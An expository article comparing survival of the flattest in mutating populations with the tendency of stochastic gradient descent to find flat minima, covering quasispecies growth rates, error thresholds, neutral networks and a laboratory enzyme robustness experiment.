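# Survival of the flattest and the preference of gradient training for flat minima

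## The two claims about flatness, and the terms they use

Survival of the flattest is an effect in evolutionary biology. When organisms mutate fast, a type that reproduces slowly can displace one that reproduces faster, so long as mutations do less damage to the slow one. A similar-sounding claim in machine learning is that the usual way of training a neural network tends to end in "flat" places, where small changes to the network's internal numbers barely change its error. Researchers in both fields talk about peaks, valleys, noise and flatness, which can make the two effects seem like the same phenomenon. If they are, anyone who wants to know which learned behaviours survive changes to a network's numbers could borrow from biologists, who know a fair amount about which traits survive heavy mutation.

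The biological claim is that when copying errors are common, a slow replicator can outcompete a faster one if more of its copies still work. For example, two self-copying computer programs might compete for processor time in a simulated world, with the fast one making three copies in the time the slow one makes two. If copying is nearly perfect, the fast program's descendants soon fill the world. But if the error rate rises until only 40 percent of the fast program's copies still work, against 80 percent of the slow program's (the numbers are invented), the fast program leaves 1.2 working copies in the time the slow one leaves 1.6, and the slow program takes over. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) saw this reversal in all twelve unequal pairs they tested in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*.

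For the machine-learning claim, suppose someone trains the same neural network twice and gets two different settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Both settings give the right answer on nearly every training example. Adding a little random noise to every weight barely changes the error for one setting but raises it sharply for the other.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found such a pair in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, averaging over either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set at each step. Either way, it reached 99.99 percent accuracy on the training images. They then searched near each solution for the worst error they could find, letting each weight move by up to a thousandth of its own size plus a thousandth. On their scale, the small-batch solution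 had a sharpness of 8.68 and the large-batch solution 925. If the training error was close to zero, as accuracy that high suggests, the error score could rise by about 0.09 near the small-batch solution and by about 9 near the large-batch one. The flatter solution also did better on images the network had never seen, with 89.2 percent right against 87.3.

Keskar and colleagues looked for the worst change to the weights rather than adding random noise. They found that even around their sharp solutions the error rose steeply in only a small share of directions, perhaps 5 percent, so a random change mostly moves the weights in directions that barely affect the error. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) is closer to the description above. It deliberately trained an image classifier into a sharp solution, then moved the weights in random directions and measured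 the error to check that the solution was sharper than a normal one.

### Terms from evolution

A genotype is an organism's full hereditary sequence. In a virus, it is a string of chemical bases. In Avida, the simulated world of the 2001 experiment, it is a circular list of computer instructions, as *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes. The phenotype is what the genotype produces, such as a body, a behaviour, or the activity of a running program. Many different genotypes can produce the same phenotype, which is why some mutations have no effect on the phenotype.

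*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines fitness as the rate at which a genotype reproduces. This rate counts a genotype's offspring regardless of how they fare. Under this definition, survival of the flattest sounds paradoxical, because the less fit type wins. It wins because of what happens to its descendants, so a definition of fitness that included their fate would remove the paradox.

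A mutation is a copying error that occurs whether or not the change helps, and usually it doesn't. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) start from the premise that most mutations that affect the phenotype are harmful. The mutation rate μ is the chance of an error at each site of the genotype each time it replicates, so a genotype of L sites copies itself exactly with probability (1 − μ)^L. With 100 sites and an error rate of one in a thousand, about 90 percent of offspring are perfect copies. At one in a hundred, only about 37 percent are, so most of the population consists of mutants, and what those mutants are like starts to matter a great deal.

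In a fitness landscape, each genotype is a location, its fitness is the height there, and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Pictures of hills are only a rough guide, because real landscapes have far more directions than a map does. A string of 100 bases, for example, has 300 neighbours, since each base can change into three others. A genotype sits on a narrow peak if most of its neighbours are much less fit than it is, and on a flat peak if most of them are about equally fit. Biologists also describe this as mutational robustness, the degree to which a genotype's mutants keep its fitness or phenotype.

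A population that mutates constantly spreads across the landscape as a cloud of related mutants, which keeps a stable shape when mutation and selection balance. Biologists call such a cloud a quasispecies. Wilke and Adami (2003) describe selection at high mutation rates as acting on the cloud and no longer on the individual. So the two programs above compete as clouds, and the one with the higher average growth wins. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* uses the term "critical mutation rate" for the rate above which a population can no longer stay on the higher, steeper peak and can stay only on the lower, flatter one.

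### Terms from training

Write w for the list of all a network's weights. The loss L(w) is a score of how badly the network does on its n training examples, averaged over them:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w),

where ℓᵢ(w) is the error on example i. Lower is better, so a good solution sits at the bottom of a valley where a fit genotype sits on top of a peak. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, trace the "loss landscape" of machine learning directly to the fitness landscape that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, turned upside down.

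The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. Working out the gradient over all the examples is expensive, so in practice each step uses a small random batch B of them, called a minibatch, which typically holds somewhere between 32 and 512 examples. The step is

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summed over the examples i in B.

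Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD (Keskar and colleagues used a common variant called Adam). It is "stochastic" because the minibatches are drawn at random. Different minibatches give slightly different gradients, so the weights jitter as the loss falls and keep jittering near the minimum. Smaller batches and larger learning rates increase the jitter.

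To say how sharp a valley is, take the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the Hessian. Its eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … are the curvatures of the valley along a set of perpendicular directions. Near the bottom, if the weights shift by a distance δᵢ along each direction i, the loss rises by roughly

½ (h₁δ₁² + h₂δ₂² + …).

A shift of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same shift along a direction of curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.00005. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the field, reports that studies of trained networks repeatedly find a few large curvatures and many more close to zero.

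Because of that lopsidedness, which of two solutions is flatter can depend on how flatness is measured, so any such comparison should state its measure. Suppose that one solution in a network of 1,000 weights has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is perfectly level in all others, while a second has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The first is a hundred times sharper if we measure the damage from the worst small step. But it is ten times flatter if we measure the average damage from adding random noise of equal size to every weight, because that average depends on the sum of the curvatures, which is 100 for the first solution and 1,000 for the second. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which works with images of handwritten digits, uses a third measure, the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures.

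The extreme case of flatness is a degenerate solution, one where the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss at all. (Zero curvature isn't quite enough for this. The function w⁴ has zero curvature at its lowest point and still rises on both sides.)

The flatness claim also has a Bayesian version, which involves no jitter and no steps. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w before seeing any data, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. If the loss L(w) is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answers over n training examples, the posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density times exp(−nL(w)). Lower loss therefore raises the density at a point, but the probability of a region is its average density times its volume. A region with a tenth of the density but a hundred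 times the volume has ten times the probability, so a wide valley can be more probable than a narrow one with slightly lower loss.

### Where the two phrases came from

Manfred Eigen proposed the quasispecies model in 1971 to describe anything that copies itself with errors (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011, *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*). Thirty years later, Wilke and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions on digital organisms. According to Caltech, where Wilke then worked, they coined "survival of the flattest" as a play on "survival of the fittest".

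In machine learning, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a search for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays about the same. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives the full argument. Weights in a flat minimum can be specified with fewer decimal places than weights in a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe and should overfit less. The paper also interprets flat minima in Bayesian terms, as "fat" maxima of the posterior.

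They built a special algorithm to search for flat minima, and it beat ordinary gradient training. They did not argue that ordinary training finds flat minima on its own. On a noisy classification task where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27 percent, their ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, and the ten that searched for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. The idea that the noise in SGD leads training to flat minima without a special algorithm spread later. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues called it a commonly held view, and their experiments supported it.

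### Three ways the claims could be alike

People who say that evolution and SGD both "prefer" flat places mean only that each process ends up there more often than they would expect from the height of the peak or the depth of the valley. The two processes may or may not be similar in other ways.

The parallel could extend to the equations. Replacing genotype with weights, fitness with some function of the loss, and mutation rate with some combination of learning rate and batch size would then turn the mathematics of a mutating population into the mathematics of training. Every theorem would carry over, including its quantitative results. For example, the critical mutation rate at which a flatter peak takes over would have an exact counterpart in the settings of a training run.

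Kucharavy and colleagues claim an equivalence of this strong kind. They consider a class of evolutionary algorithms that try random changes to the weights, score each change separately and keep the best. They argue that the chosen change converges on average to the SGD step as the number of tries per step grows without limit and the step size shrinks to zero. This is a real mathematical link, but it doesn't yet explain much about flatness, because the proof keeps only the first-order slope of the loss and curvature is a second-order effect. They also assume that mutation is rare, so that each change can spread through the population on its own merits, whereas survival of the flattest needs mutation to be common.

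In a looser sense, the two claims might share only a preference for low curvature, with a different cause in each case. A steep fitness peak is disfavoured because mutations leave too many offspring with much lower fitness. A steep valley in the loss might be disfavoured because the noise in SGD moves the weights out of it or, in the Bayesian case, because it has so little volume. If the likeness goes no further, biology is a guide only to the direction of the effect, and exceptions on one side need not appear on the other. For example, Huang and Deng, who broadly accept that SGD favours flat solutions, report that the bias can reverse when the training labels contain noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and viruses need not show an equivalent reversal.

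Alternatively, the two fields may share little more than the word "flatness". A genotype's flatness depends on how a countable set of neighbours fare, whereas a network's flatness is usually measured by second derivatives, which depend on how the network is parameterised. Huang and Deng point out that in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing what the network computes. A sceptic can fairly ask how such a quantity relates to whether mutants survive.

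The answer may depend on which kind of evolution is compared with which kind of learning. "Evolution" covers both huge populations with constant mutation and small ones where mutations are rare, and "learning" covers both SGD and Bayesian updating. One pairing could obey the same equation while another shares only vocabulary.

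## How mutation can make a lower, broader fitness peak win

In the earlier example of two self-copying programs, we assumed that each copy either worked or didn't, and we took the share that worked as given. Most real mutants fall between these extremes and have mutants of their own. A damaged copy that still reproduces adds to its line, and how much it adds depends on its descendants. To work out which type wins, we need a model that follows every genotype through many generations.

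### The growth rate of a cloud

Harris sets up such a model one generation at a time. (He uses it as a contrast with AI systems that design their successors, where changes are not random.) Number the possible genotypes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let y be the list of how many individuals of each exist. An individual of genotype m leaves f_m offspring, which is its fitness. Some of these are mutants, and Q_nm is the probability that an offspring of genotype m has genotype n. Let F be the matrix with the fitnesses along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let Q be the matrix of mutation probabilities. One round of reproduction and mutation is then

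y(t + 1) = QF y(t),

and running the model for t generations means multiplying by QF t times.

Suppose each fit individual leaves four offspring, two exact copies and two mutants, while each mutant leaves one offspring, also a mutant. A single fit individual becomes 2 fit individuals and 2 mutants, then 4 and 6, then 8 and 14, then 16 and 30. The fit share falls from 50 percent to 40, 36 and 35, and approaches a third. The total population grows by a factor of 4 in the first generation, then 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1, approaching 2.

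The same thing happens with any finite number of genotypes, provided that one eigenvalue of QF is larger than all the others. The proportions settle to the corresponding eigenvector, which describes the quasispecies. The population then grows each generation by a factor equal to that eigenvalue, the growth rate Λ, which is also the average fitness of the quasispecies. In the example, a third of the population has fitness 4 and two thirds have fitness 1, so the average is 2.

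If two clouds hardly ever mutate into each other, their sizes grow as Λ_A^t and Λ_B^t, so the one with the larger Λ wins. A 1 percent advantage in Λ multiplies the ratio of its size to the other's by about 21,000 in a thousand generations. The fitness of the best individual in each cloud matters only through its effect on Λ.

Harris also shows why selection doesn't simply push average fitness to its highest possible value. The change in average fitness over a generation is the sum of two terms. One is the variance in fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. The other is the average change in fitness that mutation causes between parent and offspring, which is usually negative. Without mutation, only the variance term remains, so average fitness can't fall, a result that goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. With mutation, the population settles where the two terms cancel.

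Some virologists have treated quasispecies theory as a rival to ordinary population genetics. Wilke's *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) shows that it uses the same mathematics as mutation-selection balance, the older theory of how selection removes harmful variants as fast as mutation supplies them. The model makes the strong assumptions that the population is infinite, reproduction is asexual, and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other genotypes are.

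### The error threshold

We can turn the small example into a model of a single fitness peak by letting the fit genotype leave W offspring, each an exact copy with probability q, while every other genotype leaves one offspring. We assume that mutants never mutate back. This is nearly true for long sequences, because a copying error would have to hit the right site and change it in the right way.

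Let x be the share of the population that has the fit genotype. The average fitness is then Wx + (1 − x). Each fit individual leaves Wq exact copies, so its share stays constant only if Wq equals the average fitness. This gives

x = (Wq − 1)/(W − 1),

which reaches zero when q falls to 1/W. In other words, a genotype with four times the fitness of its mutants survives only if more than a quarter of its offspring are exact copies.

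For a sequence of L sites with error rate μ per site, q is (1 − μ)^L, or roughly e^(−μL). The fit genotype therefore disappears at

μ_c = ln W / L.

The error threshold, μ_c, is the error rate above which the fit genotype disappears from the population. Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, plot the case W = 4 and L = 1,000, where μ_c is about 0.0014, or 1.4 errors per copy. The fit genotype makes up 48 percent of the population at an error rate of 0.0005 and 16 percent at 0.001. Above the threshold, the mutants in an infinite population spread evenly over all possible sequences. A finite population can't cover them all, so it drifts among them as a cluster.

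The threshold also limits how long a sequence can be, and extra fitness raises that limit only slowly. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a sequence with a fourfold fitness advantage can persist at lengths up to about 1,390 sites, and one with an eightfold advantage up to about 2,080.

Mutation rates differ widely between organisms. Jain and Krug list 6.5 errors per genome copy for Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria, and 0.0025 for the bacterium *E. coli*. If every error in Qβ were harmful, the formula would require the best genotype to leave about 665 times as many offspring as its mutants. Such a large advantage is hard to believe, which suggests that a single isolated peak is a poor model of the virus's fitness landscape.

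### A tall peak against a broad one

A spike has no width, so it can't show what width is worth. For that, Harris replaces the list of genotypes with a continuous space of d dimensions. Fitness at distance r from the top of a peak is

f = f₀ exp(−r²/2s²),

where f₀ is the height of the peak and s its width. Mutation moves each offspring by a random Gaussian step, with standard deviation σ in every direction.

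Suppose that the settled cloud is also Gaussian, centred on the peak, with variance c in each direction. Selection removes individuals far from the top, which shrinks the variance to cs²/(c + s²). Mutation then adds σ². In a settled cloud these two effects cancel, so

c = σ² + cs²/(c + s²).

Solving this gives c = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²))/2, and the growth rate is

Λ = f₀ (s²/(s² + c))^(d/2).

Substituting σ/2s = sinh θ and taking logarithms turns this into a simpler form, which is not in Harris's paper but is exactly equivalent to his result:

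ln Λ = ln f₀ − d · arcsinh(σ/2s).

Here arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, and arcsinh x is approximately x when x is small. Mutations that are small compared with the peak's width therefore lower ln Λ by about dσ/2s, so halving the width doubles the reduction.

Now take ten dimensions, and let a peak of height 1.5 and width 1 compete with a peak of height 1 and width 5. The formula gives these growth rates:

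| Mutation size σ | Λ on the tall, narrow peak | Λ on the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The two are equal at σ ≈ 0.101, where both have Λ ≈ 0.90, and beyond that the broad peak wins. A growth rate below 1 would mean a shrinking population if we took the offspring numbers literally, but doubling every fitness would double both growth rates and leave the crossover where it is. What matters is the ratio of the heights. For small σ, the crossover is at roughly

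σ = 2 ln(1.5) / [d (1/1 − 1/5)],

so in 100 dimensions the same two peaks would swap places at σ of about 0.01.

A single mutation does surprisingly little damage at the crossover. An offspring of the best genotype on the narrow peak has, on average, 95 percent of its parent's fitness, or about 1.43, which is still far above anything on the broad peak. The narrow peak starts to lose here because mutations accumulate over generations. If only the first generation of mutants mattered, it would keep winning until σ reached about 0.30, much higher than the actual crossover. After many generations of small steps, a typical member of the narrow peak's cloud sits about one full width from the top. The cloud on the broad peak is more spread out, with a typical distance of about 2.3, but that is less than half the width of its peak.

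This affects which measure of flatness is relevant. The curvature of −ln f at the top of a Gaussian peak is h = 1/s², so the loss from small mutations is about σ√h/2 in each direction. If the peak has different widths in different directions, these losses add up to σ/2 times the sum of the square roots of the curvatures. The average damage from one round of random noise, by contrast, depends on the plain sum of the curvatures. A population spreads further in the flatter directions, so even gentle slopes reduce its fitness more than one round of noise would suggest.

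### Robustness as part of fitness

Tejero and colleagues argue against treating survival of the flattest and survival of the fittest as two kinds of evolution. They define a genotype's effective fitness as its replication rate multiplied by the share of its offspring that keep its phenotype. At low mutation rates, that share is close to one for every genotype, so the fastest replicator has the highest effective fitness. At high mutation rates, a slower but more robust genotype may have the highest. In both cases, natural selection favours the genotype with the highest effective fitness, which depends on both robustness and replication rate.

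The same idea applies to the error threshold. In the single-peak model, the fit genotype has effective fitness Wq. The mutants, taken together, have effective fitness 1, because their offspring are always mutants too. The threshold is where the two are equal. On this account, selection still operates beyond the threshold but favours the mutants, although this is commonly described as mutation overpowering selection.

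Λ predicts the winner, and it follows from the fitnesses and the mutation probabilities, which can both be measured before the competition starts. "Survival of the fittest" is therefore a testable claim here, not just a way of calling whichever type wins fitter after the fact. The simple product of speed and copying accuracy works only when mutants never return to the original type and contribute nothing else to its success. In Harris's Gaussian model hardly any offspring are exact copies, so the product would be useless there. Λ is a property of the whole cloud, so a single replicator has an effective fitness only in relation to the mutants around it.

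If Tejero and colleagues are right, an error threshold occurs only when the fitness landscape has a flat region that the population can move to. Their analysis of lethal mutations is consistent with this. In their model, when the sequence has 20 sites and the fit type replicates five times as fast as its mutants, the threshold is an error rate of about 7.7 percent per site. Making mutations at ten of those sites lethal raises the threshold to about 15 percent, because it kills mutants that would otherwise replace the fit type.

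Wilke goes further and cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that an error threshold can exist only if no genotype is lethal. This seems to contradict the 15 percent figure. The likely explanation is that Tejero and colleagues' scheme has lethal mutations only at particular sites, so mutations at the other sites still produce many equally fit mutants. Either way, only some landscapes have a threshold. Jain and Krug describe one without it, in which each additional mutation cuts fitness by the same factor.

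### When the crossover and the error threshold come apart

Harris's Gaussian peaks also show that a broad peak can win without any error threshold. On a single Gaussian peak, the population spreads out and Λ falls as σ increases, but the population stays centred on the peak however large σ becomes. The crossover at σ ≈ 0.101 is only the point where the broad peak's growth rate overtakes the narrow peak's.

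Tejero and colleagues propose reserving "survival of the flattest" for competition between clouds that don't mutate into each other, and "error catastrophe" for the replacement of a fit type by its own mutants within one cloud. Their numerical example shows how the two can interact. Cloud A has a fit type that replicates at rate 10 and mutants that replicate at rate 6. Cloud B's fit type replicates at rate 8 and is about half as sensitive to mutation, and its mutants replicate at rate 5. Cloud A wins at low error rates, but cloud B overtakes it at about 2.8 percent per site. At 3.4 percent, A passes its own error threshold and consists only of mutants. Its growth rate then stays at 6, because the mutants' offspring are always mutants of the same fitness, while B's growth rate keeps falling. At 4.1 percent, B's growth rate drops below 6 and A wins again.

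With long sequences, the crossover may never happen at all. Wolff and Krug (2009), in *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models*, study plateaus, where fitness stays constant up to k changes from the best sequence and then drops to a common floor. They use continuous time, so fitness w and growth are rates per unit of time, with zero for a population spread over the whole space. For sequences with a two-letter alphabet, they find that the growth rate approaches

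w − γ(1 − 2√(x(1 − x)))

as the sequences get longer. Here γ is the mutation rate for the whole sequence, and x = k/L is the fraction of sites that can change harmlessly. The effect of even a small x is large. Tolerating changes at 1 percent of sites removes about 20 percent of the cost of mutation, and tolerating them at 10 percent of sites removes 60 percent.

A plateau's effective breadth depends on the number of changes it tolerates as a fraction of the sequence length, L. A plateau that tolerates two changes is broad in a sequence of 20 sites but negligible in one of 20,000. If two competing plateaus each tolerate a fixed number of changes as the sequence grows, the mutation rate at which the broader one wins falls in proportion to 1/√L. The error threshold, above which the population spreads over the whole sequence space, falls faster, in proportion to 1/L. Beyond some length, a population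 under a rising mutation rate therefore reaches the threshold first and spreads out from the high plateau without settling on the broad one. For plateaus of height 10 and 9 that tolerate one and two changes, Wolff and Krug's approximate formula puts this length at about 106 sites. Their numerical calculations put it considerably higher, as they expected for such narrow plateaus. If plateau widths grow in proportion to sequence length, the crossover to the broad plateau still occurs at any length.

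The mutation rate at which a robust genotype overtakes a fitter one is separate from the rate at which the population goes extinct. In *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005), the genotype that leaves more offspring of its own type wins. In one example, a genotype of fitness 3 mutates at twice the rate of a more robust genotype of fitness 2, and the robust genotype's mutants all die. The two are level when 25 percent of the robust genotype's offspring are mutants, because each genotype then leaves 1.5 offspring of its own type. The population dies out only at 50 percent, when the robust genotype leaves just one. With other numbers, the population can go extinct before the mutation rate is high enough for the robust genotype to win.

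### Small populations

All these results assume a population so large that chance has no effect. The simulations in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* use finite populations instead. Individuals are strings of 30 letters from a four-letter alphabet. One fitness peak has height 15 and falls to zero within two mutations, and the other has height 10 and falls to zero only after five. The tops are ten mutations apart, and half the population starts on each.

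At each step, the program draws three individuals and replaces one of them with a mutated child of the other two. It replaces the least fit of the three half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The researchers ran the program 2,000 times, for up to 10,000 generations, at each combination of population size and mutation rate. They defined the critical mutation rate as the rate at which 95 percent of runs had lost the narrow peak.

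For 100 individuals, this rate was 1.08 percent per site. It levelled off at about 1.22 percent in larger populations and fell steeply in smaller ones. The rate at which 95 percent of runs had lost the broad peak followed the same pattern. It was 1.85 percent for 100 individuals and levelled off at about 2.18 percent. Earlier experiments with digital organisms, which Wilke reviews, had found that population size hardly mattered, but they used populations of at least 250 individuals, and the curve for the narrow peak is already nearly flat at that size.

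At the critical rate for 100 individuals, 95 percent of runs lost the narrow peak and 52 percent lost the broad one, so at least 47 percent lost both. A small population can lose the few individuals on either peak by chance, so these results don't show that small populations favour flatness more strongly. The measured rate is where the population can no longer hold the narrow peak, which isn't quite the same as where the broad peak wins. We also can't predict this rate by putting the heights 15 and 10 into a formula for Λ, because the contests depend only on which individual ranks higher, not on the size of the difference.

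In a follow-up with longer genomes, Aston, Channon and colleagues (2017) found the same drop in the critical rate in small populations, regardless of how wide the peaks were or how far apart. The critical rate also fell as sequences got longer, as it did in Wolff and Krug's calculations.

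## Neutral networks and the evolution of mutational robustness

So far, a fitter type has competed with a more robust one. Now suppose that all viable genotypes are equally fit and differ only in how many of their mutants survive. A large population concentrates in the genotypes whose mutants are most likely to survive, whereas a small one spreads evenly over all the viable genotypes over time.

A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations. The standard example is RNA, which folds back on itself so that some of its bases pair up. Many sequences fold into the same pattern of pairs. If fitness depends only on that pattern, a lineage can move from one of these sequences to another, one mutation at a time, without losing fitness.

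### The eigenvalue theorem

van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a large population distributes itself over a neutral network. In their model, every genotype on the network has fitness f, and genotypes off it are so much less fit that we can ignore their descendants. An offspring carries one mutation with probability U and otherwise none. (U is a rate for the whole genotype, unlike μ, which is a rate per site.) Each genotype has K possible mutations, which for RNA means three per site. Some of these lead to other genotypes on the network, its neutral neighbours.

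Let P_s be the share of the network's population that has genotype s. Once the shares have settled, the number of individuals with each genotype grows by the same factor Λ per generation, so

Λ P_s = f [(1 − U) P_s + (U/K) Σ P_t], summed over the neutral neighbours t of s.

The first term counts exact copies and the second counts mutants arriving from neighbouring genotypes. Rearranging gives

Σ P_t = ρ P_s,

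where ρ is the same number for every genotype. This is an eigenvalue equation for the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two genotypes are neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The shares must all be positive, and in a connected network only the dominant eigenvector meets that condition, so ρ is the largest eigenvalue.

Now add up the equation over all genotypes. On the left, each P_t appears once for every neighbour that t has, so the total is the population's average number of neutral neighbours. On the right, the shares add up to 1, which leaves ρ. The average number of neutral neighbours in a large population therefore equals the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. The growth rate is

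Λ = f [1 − U(1 − ρ/K)].

The network alone determines ρ and the shares, whatever the values of U and f. The mutation rate determines how quickly the population reaches these shares and how many of its offspring die.

### A star with four leaves

If genotypes are strings of four letters, each A or B, and only AAAA and its four single mutants are viable, the neutral network is a star. AAAA, at the centre, has four neutral neighbours. The single mutants are the leaves, and each has only one neutral neighbour because its other three mutations produce strings outside the network.

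If the centre has share c of the population and each leaf has share l, the eigenvalue equation gives ρc = 4l for the centre and ρl = c for a leaf. So ρ² = 4, ρ = 2 and c = 2l. A third of the population is at the centre and a sixth is at each leaf, so the average number of neutral neighbours is (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) = 2. If the population were spread evenly, the average would be only (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. Reeves, Farr and colleagues (2015) note in *Eigenvalues of neutral networks* that the largest eigenvalue for a star with n leaves is √n.

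To see why the centre fills up, suppose each of the five strings starts with 200 individuals, each individual leaves one offspring, and 40 percent of offspring mutate. The centre loses 20 mutants to each leaf and gains 20 from each, so it still has 200. Each leaf also exchanges 20 mutants with the centre, but it loses another 60 to strings that aren't viable, which leaves it with 140. The centre's share rises from 20 percent to 26 percent, then to 30 percent in the next generation. It stops rising at a third, because by then the centre loses twice as many mutants as it gains, and its numbers shrink at the same rate as a leaf's. All individuals reproduce at the same rate, but lineages at the centre lose fewer descendants to nonviable mutations.

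A genotype's frequency also depends on what lies beyond its immediate neighbours. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, gives the example of a gene that can be present in 1 to 64 copies, where each mutation adds or removes one copy and one end of the range is lethal. Of the 63 viable genotypes, 62 have no lethal neighbour. Among those 62, the genotypes furthest from the lethal end are about 20 times as common as the nearest, because their descendants are many mutations away from it.

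van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated RNA molecules 18 bases long, using a network of 51,028 sequences that all fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 possible mutations. On average 12.0 of them are neutral, but the number ranges from 1 to 24. The largest eigenvalue is about 15.7. The researchers ran populations of 10,000 molecules, starting some from a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours and others from one with only 5. Both kinds converged to an average of about 15.7, which is 31 percent more than an even spread would give.

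### One genotype at a time

Individuals accumulate at the centre of the star because those at the centre and those at the leaves coexist. In a population of M individuals, about MU mutants arise per generation. But if MU is far below 1, each mutant either dies out or takes over the population before the next one appears, so nearly everyone has the same genotype at any time.

Such a population moves over the network as a random walk. A mutant off the network soon disappears. A neutral mutant has no advantage, so it takes over with probability 1/M, the same chance as any other individual. The probability of moving to a particular neighbour in one generation is therefore

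MU × (1/K) × (1/M) = U/K,

which is the same for every link and in both directions. Over a long time, this walk spends equal time at every genotype, the simplest case of a stationary distribution under rare mutation. On the star, it leaves the centre four times as often as it leaves any one leaf, but it can return from four leaves. It spends a fifth of its time at each string, and the average number of neutral neighbours is 1.6.

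The population gains no extra robustness because when a leaf's mutants die, copies of that leaf replace them, and there are no individuals at the centre to benefit.

This result depends on the walk staying where it is when a mutation fails. If it instead kept drawing mutations until it found a neutral one, it would spend half its time at the centre of the star and average 2.5 neutral neighbours, more than the large population has. On the RNA network, the same rule gives about 13.0, below the large population's 15.7. A single wandering genotype can therefore favour well-connected places, but only under a different rule of movement, and its preference can be stronger or weaker than a population's.

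The theorem's value applies when MU is much greater than 1, and the even spread applies when MU is much less than 1. In the RNA simulations, with populations of 20 to 10,000 and U from 0.01 to 0.5, the average number of neutral neighbours depended only on the product MU. It was about 12.0 when MU was below 1, then rose steadily and levelled off at 15.7 when MU reached about 500.

A rough calculation helps to explain why the product MU had to be so large. Two genotypes on this network typically differ by 3.4 neutral neighbours out of 54 possible mutations, or about 6 percent, so one loses about 0.06U more of its offspring than the other. Chance outweighs selection when the difference in growth is much smaller than 1/M, so MU has to be well above 16 before selection reliably favours the genotype with more neutral neighbours.

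Unlike survival of the flattest, the evolution of robustness on a neutral network doesn't require a high mutation rate. A population of a million with one mutation per thousand offspring has an MU of 1,000. At that rate, robustness gives each individual very little advantage, but the advantage only has to outweigh chance, not a difference in replication speed.

### The experiment on an enzyme

Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, compared the two regimes in the laboratory using a cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules, produced in the bacterium *E. coli*. In each generation, they copied the gene with an error-prone reaction that introduced 1.4 mutations per copy on average. A mutant counted as functional if it had at least 75 percent of the original parent's activity, and all functional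 mutants counted as equally fit.

For the small-population regime, the researchers evolved 22 populations of one sequence each for 25 generations. They tested one mutant per generation, keeping it if it was functional and otherwise returning to the previous sequence, as in the random walk. For the large-population regime, they evolved one population for 15 generations, testing 435 mutants in each generation and pooling equal amounts of all the functional ones to start the next.

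They measured robustness as the share of 435 new mutants that still worked:

| Generation | One large population | 22 one-sequence populations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 5 | 45% | 43% |
| 10 | 46% | 40% |
| 15 | 50% | 39% |
| 20 | not run | 37% |
| 25 | not run | 39% |

The final gap, 50 percent against 39, is far larger than the sampling error of about 2 points on each figure. But most of it comes from the small populations losing robustness, and the large population's rise from 48 to 50 percent could easily be chance. The large population may have gained little because the parent was already robust. The researchers took the parent from one of two populations of 174 in which they had evolved the enzyme for 16 generations, to let it adjust to a milder test than the one it had been engineered for. Populations of that size, with about four mutations per gene, may have favoured robust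 sequences.

Bloom and colleagues also used only one large population, because the theory predicts that large populations all behave alike. But their statistical test compares batches of mutants, so it can't show how much a second large population would have differed.

Proteins from the large population also withstood higher temperatures and more urea, a chemical that unfolds proteins. This extra stability gives a physical explanation for their robustness, since a more stable protein can lose some stability to a mutation and still fold. As expected if it tolerated more mutations, the large population accumulated them faster, with 10.3 per gene after 15 generations compared with 5.6 in the small populations.

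From these data, the researchers estimated that the largest eigenvalue of the enzyme's neutral network, divided by the number of possible mutations, was 0.51, but that an average functional gene could tolerate only about 35 percent of single mutations, which would give it some 1,500 functional neighbours. The second estimate is uncertain because it averages the results of two methods, 0.28 and 0.43.

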